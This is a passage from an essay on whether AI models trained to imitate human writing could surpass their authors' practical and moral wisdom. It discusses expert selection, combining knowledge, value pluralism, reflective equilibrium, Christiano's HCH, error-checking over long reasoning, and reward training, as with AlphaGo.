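Common causes suggest a rough way to tell which agreements to trust. When people with opposed interests and different educations reach the same verdict, the merits of the case are more likely to explain their agreement. When the people who agree all gain from the verdict, their number is much weaker evidence. By this standard, a Quaker reader in 1738 had grounds to doubt the slaveholders' consensus without first deciding whether Lay was right. But a plain vote cannot take this into account, because it counts answers regardless of what led people to give them. A model trained on the writing of 1738 would have agreed with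 Lay only if something had led it to give his 57,000 words more weight than their share of the text.

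## Choosing the best-informed author and combining what several know

Some writers get extra weight on a subject because they write about it more than others do. The proof that a perfect copy never beats its best author assumed that every author answers every question equally often. Without that assumption, the mixture gives more weight on each question to the people who usually write about it, so a copy can outscore every one of its authors, even at temperature 1.

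A model that has learned the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist when the question is about water and like an entomologist when it is about bugs. Cunningham calls this specialization. His example is a program that learns to find tumours from labelled scans. If a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals', the program could do better across the whole collection than either of them.

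### What selection requires

Abreu and colleagues call the same effect skill selection. Suppose Willa is right about 90% of family questions and 50% of cardiac ones, while Daphne, the cardiologist, is right about 90% of cardiac questions and 50% of family ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, both women score 70%. A copy's score depends on how much of the text on each subject comes from the woman who knows it better.

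| Expert's share of the text on her subject | Copy's score at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% |

In the first case the copy beats both women by 12 points, although every answer it gives is one that at least one of them would give. In the last case it does worse than either, because it mostly answers cardiac questions as Willa would and family questions as Daphne would.

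Theorem 2.1 of the same paper gives a condition that two authors' writing must meet. Let g(a|x) be the share of the text on question x that author a wrote, and let rₓ(a) be that author's expected reward on the question. An exact copy can beat both a and b only if

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, each author must tend to write more than the other on the questions she answers better.

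The proof starts from the copy's expected reward on a question, which is g(a|x)rₓ(a) + g(b|x)rₓ(b). The two shares add up to 1, so the copy's advantage over a is g(b|x)(rₓ(b) − rₓ(a)), and its advantage over b is g(a|x)(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)). The copy beats both authors only if both advantages are positive on average. Their sum is the expression in the theorem. In the first row of the table each advantage is 0.12, so the expression equals 0.24. In the last row it equals −0.24.

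Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. Suppose a is right 90% of the time on one subject and 60% on another, while b is right half the time on both. If a writes 80% of the text on the first subject and half of the text on the second, the expression is positive. But a is the better author on both subjects, so b's contributions only lower the copy's average accuracy, to about 69% compared with a's 75%.

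Selecting the better-informed author matters most where averaging fails. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose also that Willa scores 50% on cardiac questions because half of her fixed beliefs about them are wrong, while Daphne's few mistakes are random slips, and that their roles are reversed on family questions. If the expert on each topic writes 80% of the text about it, the right answer is the most probable one even where the other woman has a misconception, so the model gets every question right at temperature 0. If the expert writes 20%, the misconception is more probable wherever there is one, and the model's score at temperature 0 falls to 50%.

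Well-informed authors can also be too rare to write most of the text on their own subject. Suppose 100 authors each understand a different one of 100 subjects and know nothing about the rest. Each writes about her own subject five times as often as about any other, so the expert on a subject writes 5 of every 104 passages about it. A model that copied this writing at temperature 1 would be right about 5% of the time across all subjects, compared with 1% for each author, but it would still be wrong about 95% of the time.

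Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the same network of invented facts they used to test majority voting. They sorted the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each simulated expert more accurate on some clusters than on others. Every expert was right about only 1% of the facts overall in one set of runs and 10% in another. A setting called α controlled how strongly experts favored the clusters they knew when choosing what to write about. At α = 1, an expert never wrote about a cluster she knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, she included facts from such a cluster a fifth as often as facts from one she had mastered.

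With enough experts, the model became almost perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it did better the closer α was to 1. But the researchers did not try values of α below 0.8, and the experts' errors were again random. So the result doesn't show how well selection works when most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, which is the problem the researchers hoped selection would solve.

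### Who writes about how to live

Nobody seems to have measured which row of the table fits writing about how to live. Johnson and colleagues point out that most people are wise at some times and foolish at others. This is encouraging, because selection works only if different authors are good at different things. People also often write about what they have been through. Widows write about grief, hospice nurses about dying, and former gamblers about gambling.

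However, while medical training and journal standards limit who writes about cardiology, anyone can publish an opinion about marriage, however ill-informed. Cunningham warns that on conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and partisan politics, the people who talk the most sometimes seem to be the least accurate. In October 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos by listing them as if they were facts, presumably because most people who write about Virgos believe in astrology.

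Many moral questions are partisan too. Confidence makes people want to write, and someone who sees the difficulties may decide that she has nothing to add. The people who know most about caring for a sick parent may be too busy doing it to write about it. The 1738 corpus on slavery was an extreme case of the last row of the table, since the people who knew most about slavery could hardly publish. The share of text by well-informed authors probably varies a great deal by topic, and may be much higher for grief than for the ethics of immigration.

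The wording of a question matters too. Cunningham quotes a blogger as saying that ChatGPT gives a more intelligent answer to a more intelligent question, much as it answers in Spanish when asked in Spanish. This helps people who already know how the well-informed talk. But someone who badly needs advice about a violent husband may describe him only as "stressed" and get the usual advice about stressed husbands.

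Further training can also weaken a model's ability to choose the best-informed author. Developers often pay people to write example answers, and Cunningham points out that training on these is still imitation, but of a smaller group who are mostly not experts. He thinks it improves performance on most benchmarks but could make the model worse at using specialist knowledge.

Even a model that always picks the best author for a question gives only that author's answer, so it doesn't refute the stricter reading of premise 2. To refute that reading, a model has to answer well a question that every author would have answered badly.

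### Answering questions that no author could

Cunningham calls this interpolation. In his mathematical example, two people each observe something different, which can be restated with a field of wheat. Suppose two farmers know that a field yields 15 tonnes with irrigation and fertilizer. One also tries it without irrigation and gets 9 tonnes, and the other tries it without fertilizer and gets 11. Neither farmer knows what the field would yield with no irrigation or fertilizer.

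A model that learned from both farmers' records could estimate the yield without irrigation or fertilizer. Going without irrigation lowers the yield by 6 tonnes and going without fertilizer lowers it by 4, so going without both should leave 5. Neither farmer could have worked this out alone. But the estimate assumes that the two losses add up. If fertilizer does little good on dry soil, the true yield without either would be higher than 5 tonnes.

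In 2023 Cunningham had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no person could. His best evidence, which was indirect, was that GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan although only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. He infers that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could, presumably by drawing on training text in other languages.

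Abreu and colleagues tested this directly, again with invented facts. Each question required two facts, as in "Which award did the screenwriter of this film receive?" One simulated expert knew who had written the film, and another knew which award that writer had won, but no expert knew both. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the experts wrote nothing false. The researchers trained a small, billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts, to teach it the form of the question.

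The more of these examples the model was trained on, the better it did on questions that needed facts from two different experts. With all 80,000, it answered 34% correctly. Always giving the most common answer to the second part of the question, such as the most common award, would have scored about 20%. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so it failed mostly because it didn't combine them. Training on several wordings of each single fact raised the score to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

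When the researchers had the model write out the middle step, in this case the screenwriter's name, its score rose above 60%. They note that this turns combination into selection. Once the name is written out, some expert could have answered the rest of the question.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for why a model should learn to join facts. Memorizing two-step answers requires storing an entry for each one, while working them out requires storing only the single facts and a procedure for joining them, which takes a fixed amount of space. A learner that always selects the simplest explanation will therefore start joining facts once it has seen enough two-step examples. The network contained about 54,500 single facts, so 80,000 examples should have been enough unless the procedure takes up a very large amount of space. The model's 34% suggests that real training only loosely favors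 the simplest explanation.

Combining what several people know could matter for practical wisdom. Suppose a hospice nurse writes that many dying people long to see their children reconciled, and a probate lawyer writes that families settle disputes over a house much more easily before anyone has read the will. A model that has learned from both might advise Willa to raise the subject of the house now, while everyone can still discuss it with her, which neither the nurse nor the lawyer had reason to suggest.

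But the test made combination easier than it would be in a case like Willa's. The model could tell from the wording of each question which two facts to look for, and both facts were simply true. A person with a family problem seldom knows which two pieces of advice to combine. Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model develops an ability that none of its authors had. Moral progress may sometimes require something similar, such as a new moral concept.

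### Whether moral truths hang together

The sum about the wheat field depended on an assumption about how the facts were related. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much broader assumption of this kind in a 2024 interview. Asked how a model could learn about the world from incomplete and partly false text, he replied that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and that lies do not fit into it.

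In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Queloz (2025) accepts that such a web would help. To form one, truths must be consistent, meaning they don't contradict one another, and coherent, meaning they support one another. He borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single x on it. If you know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column, even if nobody wrote that down.

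Because true claims fit together, they can also expose errors. If several witnesses to a crime agree on a false story, a detective may believe them at first. But the story will probably conflict with something the detective establishes independently, which gives the detective reason to doubt all of it. A model could in principle fill gaps and correct mistakes in its corpus the same way, by looking for the account that fits together best.

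Queloz doubts that this works for questions about what is good and what to do. He relies on value pluralism, a view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, and that no single value underlies them all. They also hold that these values often conflict, and that no common scale or general ranking settles the conflicts. They conclude that truths about values need not fit together into one system.

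Two moral reasons can conflict without either being mistaken, whereas if one map puts Paris west of Prague and another puts it east, at least one map is wrong. Someone may have good reason to tell a friend a painful truth and also good reason to spare her feelings. The person has to judge which reason matters more in this case, and may rightly regret acting against the other. A model that treated every such conflict as an error to be corrected would end up with a worse picture of morality than the one it started with.

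Some philosophers of science, such as Nancy Cartwright, think that even scientific truths form a patchwork of separate models. Queloz replies that these models all describe one material world and fit together well within each field, whereas morality has no comparable world to describe. Our values came from many traditions, and he sees no reason to expect them to fit together.

Queloz thinks that teaching a model about conflicts of value doesn't solve the problem. He discusses Kaleido, a model designed to represent these conflicts. If someone describes lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being and scores how relevant each one is. Queloz finds this useful because it may remind people of something they had overlooked. But GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training data, so the scores mainly reflect how likely GPT-4 would be to mention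 each consideration, not how important it is in a particular person's situation. Kaleido also still has no way to infer values missing from its data.

Queloz also argues that the person who will act has to do some of this judging herself. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can learn every relevant consideration from an adviser and still have to decide which matters most to her. Leuenberger (2025) replied to him in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*. Queloz (2025) reports in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that she takes the personal nature of such decisions to count against AI advisers tailored to their users and in favour of general ones. He answers that both kinds are limited because morality is unsystematic.

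This part of Queloz's argument doesn't support the limit argument, because it applies equally to human advisers. Even the wisest author in the corpus cannot decide for someone else which career matters more to her. If two careers are equally reasonable even after full reflection, an idealized reflector might not favour either, so a model that declined to choose would not have fallen short. Queloz's first argument is more serious, because it gives a reason to expect that combining what several authors know will produce fewer new answers in ethics than in geography or chemistry, although he allows that models may find other ways to go beyond their data.

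### Advice that is wise only within its own tradition

Leong worries that principles from different traditions can each be wise but become foolish when combined. Warren Buffett might give wise advice on becoming rich, and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development. But advice that helps with one goal may hinder the other, and a person who follows some of each may reach neither. Leong also thinks commitment can be valuable in itself. Someone who devotes herself entirely to programming or entirely to art may do better than someone who divides her time and succeeds at neither.

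His worry exposes a weakness in the theorems' measure of success, which is the average score of answers graded separately. A model that answers questions about money as Buffett would and questions about peace of mind as the Dalai Lama would might get a perfect score on both subjects. Yet a user who asked about both could get one plan for working all weekend and another for spending it in meditation. Neither man would have given her both plans, even though each plan is as good as the best author's on that subject.

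Pure imitation offers some protection within a single conversation, because a base model tends to keep writing as the kind of author it started with. This protection weakens when the subject changes, since a new subject makes different authors more likely.

Leong suggests several remedies: training the model to be consistent with itself, favouring advice that fits the model's earlier advice, or having simulated advisers discuss which principles suit the case, as in the imitation-based approach he prefers. He calls his assessments "hot-takes" and notes that sceptics might find even the wisest people very inconsistent. If so, keeping to one author would not guarantee coherent advice either.

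The first two remedies could also make matters worse if Queloz is right. A model can easily give consistent answers by dropping one side of every conflict, like an adviser who only ever recommends saving money. To help someone torn between two ways of living, a model would do better to explain that its advice reflects only one of them and what the person would give up by choosing it.

### Bringing moral views into agreement

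Queloz states his conclusion as conditional on value pluralism, which is controversial. Utilitarians, for example, hold that everything valuable matters to the extent that it contributes to a single good, such as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. If they are right, moral truths are closely connected, and a model could in principle infer many of them from a few.

Pluralists can also accept that moral beliefs sometimes support one another. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we would want to be treated, which nearly every Christian around them accepted. Anyone could then ask whether the slaveholders would want to be enslaved. The protesters needed only a familiar principle and an honest look at a practice, not a complete system of ethics. A model that learned from the writing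 of that time might also have applied the principle to slavery, even if few of the writers had.

But noticing a conflict between beliefs doesn't show which one to give up. The slaveholders could have resolved theirs by deciding that the rule did not cover the people they enslaved. Concluding that they should free those people instead requires a reason beyond the conflict itself.

The best-known method for making such choices is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgements they are most confident in after thinking calmly, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person may revise either, depending on which seems more credible given everything else. In the more demanding version, the person also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.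 The process continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

Reflective equilibrium can lead to pluralism, and it doesn't require moral truths to fit together neatly from the start. Someone might conclude that honesty and kindness both matter and that neither always outweighs the other. These beliefs are consistent, because it can be true both that telling a friend the truth would be honest and that keeping quiet would be kind, but she still has no rule for deciding between them.

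People seem to manage without such a rule by learning from cases, and a model can learn from far more cases than a person can. Queloz grants that a sophisticated model could learn to predict reliably what people would consider relevant. That would help it weigh honesty against kindness roughly as people do, even in combinations of circumstances that no author has described. But this ability would not correct a weighing that nearly everyone gets wrong.

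Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium for a similar reason. He argued that if the starting judgements are prejudices, making them fit together only rearranges the prejudices. A model that started from the most common judgements of 1738 might have built a coherent defence of slavery. The demanding version offers some protection, because it includes opposing theories and would have required the model to consider the best arguments against slavery as well as the most common ones. A corpus contains a wider range of such arguments than any of its authors has read.

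After reading the arguments, the person also has to compare each one with many cases, revise something, and check how the revision affects everything else. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, since nobody can examine every relevant argument. A model might get further than any author has, but only if it can keep reasoning soundly throughout such a long process.

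## Reasoning for longer than any author did

Much of the difference between an idealized reflector and an ordinary person is thinking and checking that nobody has time for, though a person could take each individual step. In the same way, a child who knows the multiplication table and how to carry could multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each, given enough paper and patience.

This suggests another reply to premise 2. A model might get further than the best author by taking more steps of reasoning, even if none of its steps is better than the author's. Imitation alone is not enough, because a model that imitated an essayist perfectly would also stop thinking where she did. Someone has to make the model continue, for example by giving it its own conclusions to reason from.

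### Defining what a person would conclude after centuries

The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out a version of this idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), before large language models existed. He starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places it in an imaginary environment where the person has enormous computing power and can think for as long as they like. Eventually the person settles on a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is. The AI's goal is to maximize that function, whatever it turns out to be. Christiano saw some virtue in leaving the philosophy to someone with more time, while people in the present concentrate on avoiding catastrophe.

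The definition is exact even if nobody ever runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That definition takes one line, but nobody can compute n exactly, and the hope is that an AI could approximate it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it after idealized reflection.

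Christiano claimed that his 2012 proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control one. The blog post's author objects that the technical details conceal moral choices, such as whether the simulated brain should feel hunger. Hunger makes the author less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what it is like also helps people sympathize with those who suffer. After centuries of simulated thought, a small choice like this could change the conclusion. The designers would also have to decide how long to run the simulation, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about that.

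### A person who consults copies of himself

Christiano's later scheme uses many copies of a person in place of centuries of reasoning. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in 2016, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The scheme is called HCH, which stands for the title of the post. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", although he thought it had plenty of problems.

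A commenter pointed out that many different machines might fit the definition. For example, if Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers yes fits, and so does one that always answers no. Limiting the depth removes the ambiguity, because the copies of Hugh at the lowest level have no machine and must answer alone, and their answers determine the answers at every level above.

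Even with a limit, the process can involve far more thinking than one person could do. If each copy works for only an hour and asks three questions, and there are twelve levels, the number of copies is 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹¹, or 265,720. Together they do more than 130 years of full-time work on one question.

A language model could play the part of Hugh. Christiano calls the prediction program P and distinguishes two ways to use it. Someone could ask P directly what the whole process would conclude, which is much like prompting a model for the advice of a person who has reflected for centuries. Or P could predict only what Hugh would say after consulting the machine, with P also supplying the machine's answers in the same way. Christiano expects this second method to predict the ideal process less accurately, but it is easier to build. It also stays closer to the model's training data, which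 includes many examples of what people write after hearing three opinions but none of what they write after a century of study.

Christiano notes that the second method cannot be more capable than P, and he suspects that it would be less capable. This limit differs from premise 2, because P's abilities may exceed those of its authors. He also hopes that the answers would match Hugh's considered judgement, but only if Hugh starts out reasonably prudent and wise.

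### One round on Willa's house

Suppose Willa asks whether to leave her house to her children in equal shares or to give more to the daughter who has nursed her for six years. The model first writes the questions Hugh would want answered. He might ask what the daughter gave up, how siblings usually react to an unequal will, and whether parents owe their children equal treatment. It then answers each one in a paragraph, as a fresh copy of Hugh would. Finally, it reads the three paragraphs and writes Hugh's advice, which might be to leave equal shares but pay the daughter now for her care, and to tell the others why.

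The model has imitated Hugh at three small tasks: choosing questions, answering a narrow question, and weighing a few paragraphs. People do all of these in writing every day. Only text passes from one copy to another, so the copy that writes the advice receives the paragraphs without the thinking behind them. The copy that described how siblings react may have no information about the six years of nursing.

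Errors can enter at every stage. If no copy asks whether the daughter has been living in the house rent-free, her free housing will not affect the advice. One copy may write that siblings sometimes resent an unequal will, and the next may treat this as the usual outcome. The last copy may weigh three good paragraphs badly. And if Hugh assumes without noticing that daughters ought to look after their parents, every copy of him will assume it too.

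Leong's plan reduces the last danger by imitating several people. Developers would take a model trained on internet text and train it further, first on cleaner and more serious writing, then on the words of everyone they consider wise. Finally, they would make a separate version for each person. In a debate about the house, one simulated adviser might defend equal shares for the sake of peace. Another might answer that equal shares would be ungrateful and challenge the assumption about daughters. But a debate can go wrong if the more eloquent adviser wins, or if a simulated adviser gives an opinion on something the real person never thought about.

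Developers can at least test how well a simulated adviser resembles the real one. As Leong points out, asking a living adviser whether she would ever give certain advice is easier than finding out whether the advice is unwise. For a dead author, developers can hold back some of the writing and test how well the model predicts it. Living advisers can also answer the questions where the model's predictions of their answers are least certain, and reconsider places where they seem to contradict themselves.

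Living advisers could use the AI to become wiser, which would make them better people to imitate. Leong uses the term "wisdom explosion" for a process in which a system keeps improving its own wisdom until it is wiser than any human. He is most optimistic about swarms of simulated advisers that organize themselves rather than follow a fixed format such as debate.

### How errors accumulate, and what checking changes

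In the simplest model of a long argument, the conclusion depends on every step. If each step is sound with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are sound with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.99, that probability is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. It drops below one half at the 69th step.

A mistake often does less damage in a real argument, because several reasons may support the same conclusion. The advice to pay Willa's daughter now might still be right despite a mistake about how siblings react. But in the process with 265,720 copies, about 2,700 answers would be unsound even if each were 99% reliable, and a mistake near the top could cause errors in everything that follows.

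Now suppose a checker examines each step, and the model redoes any step that the checker rejects. Among the steps that pass,

odds of being unsound = original odds × P(accept | unsound) / P(accept | sound)

The original odds that a step is unsound are 1 to 99. A checker that accepts every sound step and only a tenth of the unsound ones reduces those odds to 1 to 990 among the steps it accepts, which makes a very large difference over a long argument.

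| Checking | All of 100 steps sound | All of 1,000 steps sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| One checker that catches 90% of errors | 90% | 36% |
| Two such checkers with independent oversights | 99% | 90% |
| Two such checkers that miss the same errors | 90% | 36% |

So the second checker is worth having only if it catches errors that the first one misses. The formula also shows that a checker helps only if it accepts sound steps more often than unsound ones. If it accepts both equally often, the odds stay the same, however many steps it rejects. If it accepts persuasive mistakes more often than awkward truths, checking makes the argument worse.

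Mathematics meets these requirements unusually well, because each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A checker can apply the rules without being able to find the proof. Parts of Willa's problem can also be checked. A lawyer can confirm what the law allows, and a copy of Hugh can notice that two paragraphs contradict each other. But if one step is the judgement that peace in the family matters more than gratitude, a checker can only compare it with another judgement of the same kind. When that other judgement comes from another copy of Hugh, the last row of the table probably fits best. Leong's simulated advisers would do better on errors that some of them do not share.

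### Whether longer reasoning helps when nobody can check the answer

Early language models were poor at checking their own work. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their answers without telling them which were wrong. The models' accuracy generally fell, because they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Models have since become much better at catching their own mistakes in mathematics and programming, largely through training that rewards answers that can be verified as correct.

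Writing out intermediate steps also helped more in some subjects than in others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) analysed more than 100 earlier papers and tested 14 models. Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and formal logic, and much less with other kinds of question. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in September 2024, when it introduced o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. People strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to those of an earlier model, GPT-4o, on mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks.

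Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. In one task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, which mattered most, and more to details that only sounded relevant, such as sleep and stress. Giving the models a few examples with the right answers largely fixed the problem.

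Something similar could easily happen with advice. A model given longer to think about Willa's will might find more considerations and give too much weight to the weakest. In the experiment, supplying the right answers corrected the models, but nobody can supply them for moral questions.

These studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, and most of the questions had known answers. They give a reason not to assume that the gains in mathematics extend to moral questions, but they don't measure whether those gains carry over.

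### Thinking that never reached the page

The claim that a model can imitate good steps of reasoning assumes that the model has seen such steps. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, objects that models learn mostly from finished work. For example, a model can read the Sherlock Holmes stories without learning how Arthur Conan Doyle worked out the plots. Similarly, a corpus mostly contains the results of long multiplication rather than the method children learn at school. In ten attempts, GPT-4 never correctly multiplied 3,523 by 5,573.

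The post also describes a partial remedy. Google had trained a model on the sequence of edits that programmers made, and the model then built programs in stages, much as a person would. But if a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the edits didn't record those thoughts. The post said it could be proved wrong if, for example, models learned to talk themselves through complex problems step by step. They have since done so in many technical fields.

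Written records of moral thinking vary in how much of the thinking they include. Court judgments and philosophical papers give reasons, but their authors usually wrote them after reaching a conclusion and left out the false starts. Diaries and letters include more of the hesitation. Leong would ask living advisers to write out reasoning so basic that they would normally skip it. This should help if they know their own reasons. But in Yudkowsky's example, Fred mistakes his hatred of Steve for a wish to protect others. He would write down that wish as his reason, and a model would learn it.

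Sometimes there may be no steps to write down. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, retells a story about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Someone asked him to find a house on a street numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, such that the house numbers to its left and to its right have the same sum. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that solved every puzzle of this type. When asked how he had done it, he said it was simple and that he had known the form of the answer the minute he heard the problem.

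The post asks whether many people reasoning in explicit steps could match such insight. In this case they could at least confirm it by addition, since on a street of 288 houses the answer is number 204, and the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. A woman with long experience of people may see just as quickly that her friend's new business partner is dishonest, and be equally unable to explain how she knows. A model might learn to imitate her verdicts without the steps, since it also makes each prediction without writing out its reasons. But nobody could use arithmetic to confirm an insight about a moral question.

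### Few examples of reflection that lasted

A training corpus contains many records of people thinking about a question for an afternoon, but very few of people pursuing one carefully for a century. The Quakers' debate about slavery comes close. Quakers in Germantown protested against slavery in 1688, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting forbade its members to own slaves 88 years later, in 1776. But several generations took part, and much of what changed was who had influence in the meetings, so the record is only partly a record of reasoning.

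The scheme with Hugh seems to avoid this problem, because no copy needs to think for more than an hour. But the copies at the top have to judge the results of an enormous amount of work they did not do. They may receive a conclusion that sounds absurd and have to decide whether the copies below have discovered something or made a mistake. People learn to make such decisions in science by seeing which strange results are later confirmed. They have far less experience with strange moral conclusions that rest on a century of argument.

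### Copies of people who are bad at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, warns designers not to assume that humans themselves are safe. A plan that relies on simulated people inherits whatever makes real people unreliable. He points out that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods seem different, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. When Forethought interviewed him for its podcast, it asked whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

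One human weakness Dai has in mind is the pursuit of status. He thinks that people hold moral views largely to gain it, and that they rarely admit this because talking about status lowers their own. A simulated debate between advisers could reproduce this competition for status along with the arguments. Dai also worries that people don't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Longer reflection gives a person more chances to meet such an argument, and if they accept it, they may use it to judge everything that comes later.

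Dai accepts that an idealized person, such as a simulated brain in familiar surroundings, could be safer than a real one. Such a person might have no rivals to impress and no reason to hurry. These pressures are harder to remove from a language model because it learned from text that people mostly wrote for an audience. Even if the prompt mentions no audience, the model still imitates writing that was influenced by one.

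### Different routes to different conclusions

Even flawless reasoning might not lead everyone to the same conclusions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. On the view Carlsmith is examining, no independent moral truth settles which description is right.

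The order of reflection may also matter. The books someone reads first, or the experiences they have first, might change the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and experience everything. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop reflecting. If someone proposes that ten copies of him should think for a thousand years, he asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

More steps can make these differences larger. Suppose each step moves a person's view one unit in a random direction along a line, and nothing pulls it back. After 100 steps it will typically be about 10 units from its start, and after 10,000 steps about 100 units. Two people who began in the same place would also drift apart. Proofs can limit this drift in mathematics. Facts, consistency and people's strongest convictions can limit it in moral reflection, but someone who reflects for long enough may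 revise those convictions too.

Carlsmith imagines the far end of this process as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors, and it cannot explain this ideal to him. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or has lost touch with everything he cares about. A model that reasoned for long enough might put its users in the same position, deciding whether to trust advice they cannot understand.

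Carlsmith thinks idealized selves can still be useful. He thinks they might disagree about a great deal but agree on some things, such as that he should not devote his life to eating bricks. He suggests treating them as possible advisers, while the person who consults them remains responsible for choosing.

This also suggests running a model's long reasoning a hundred times, varying the order of the arguments and the simulated people who take part. If the runs reached a hundred different conclusions, any one of them would reflect the path of its run more than the merits of the question. If nearly all the runs reached the same answer, and few authors had ever given it, that would be some evidence that the extra steps had led to an improvement. The evidence would be stronger if the simulated people had started from opposed views, as with agreement among authors.

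## Training by reward instead of imitation

Prompting, averaging and longer reasoning all use a model that has learned to predict what people write. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes what the model learns, so it challenges premise 1 of the limit argument, that training makes the model match human writing.

### How Go programs stopped learning from people

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go, by imitation. A neural network trained on about 30 million positions from strong human players' games learned to predict the next move correctly 57% of the time. Versions of the network then played one another, and training made the winner's moves more likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation. In March 2016 the full program, which also searched ahead through possible moves, beat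 Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would have chosen its most famous move of the match at about 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned without human games, starting from the rules and random moves and improving only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind's researchers trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played Go less well.

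Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover these programs, because it assumes that a model only imitates. AlphaGo Zero could improve without a better player to copy because the rules of Go determine who has won.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI in general to learn this way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence on many important topics. They expect developers to run out of human writing good enough to improve a strong model, and they point out that existing texts don't contain theorems no one has discovered yet. They want most training data to come from the AI's own experience of acting and observing the results, so that the data get better as the AI does.

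Silver and Sutton imagine an AI that learned to reason from people of the past. It might explain a physical problem by spirits if it learned from people of 5,000 years ago, or by Newton's mechanics if it learned from people of 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. An AI that cannot test what it has learned will, they write, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They therefore accept something close to the limit argument for models that only imitate, and conclude that developers should rely less on imitation.

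### What a reward does to the probabilities

Developers often restrain reward training, because a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. A common method is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to some question, r(y) the reward for that answer, and p(y) its probability after training. The training then tries to maximize

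Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained model behaves exactly like the base model and grows as the two move apart. The number β sets how heavily this counts. The best possible result is

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). We can check this by rewriting the quantity to be maximized as β ln Z minus β times the divergence of p from this formula. Training can't change β ln Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p follows the formula exactly.

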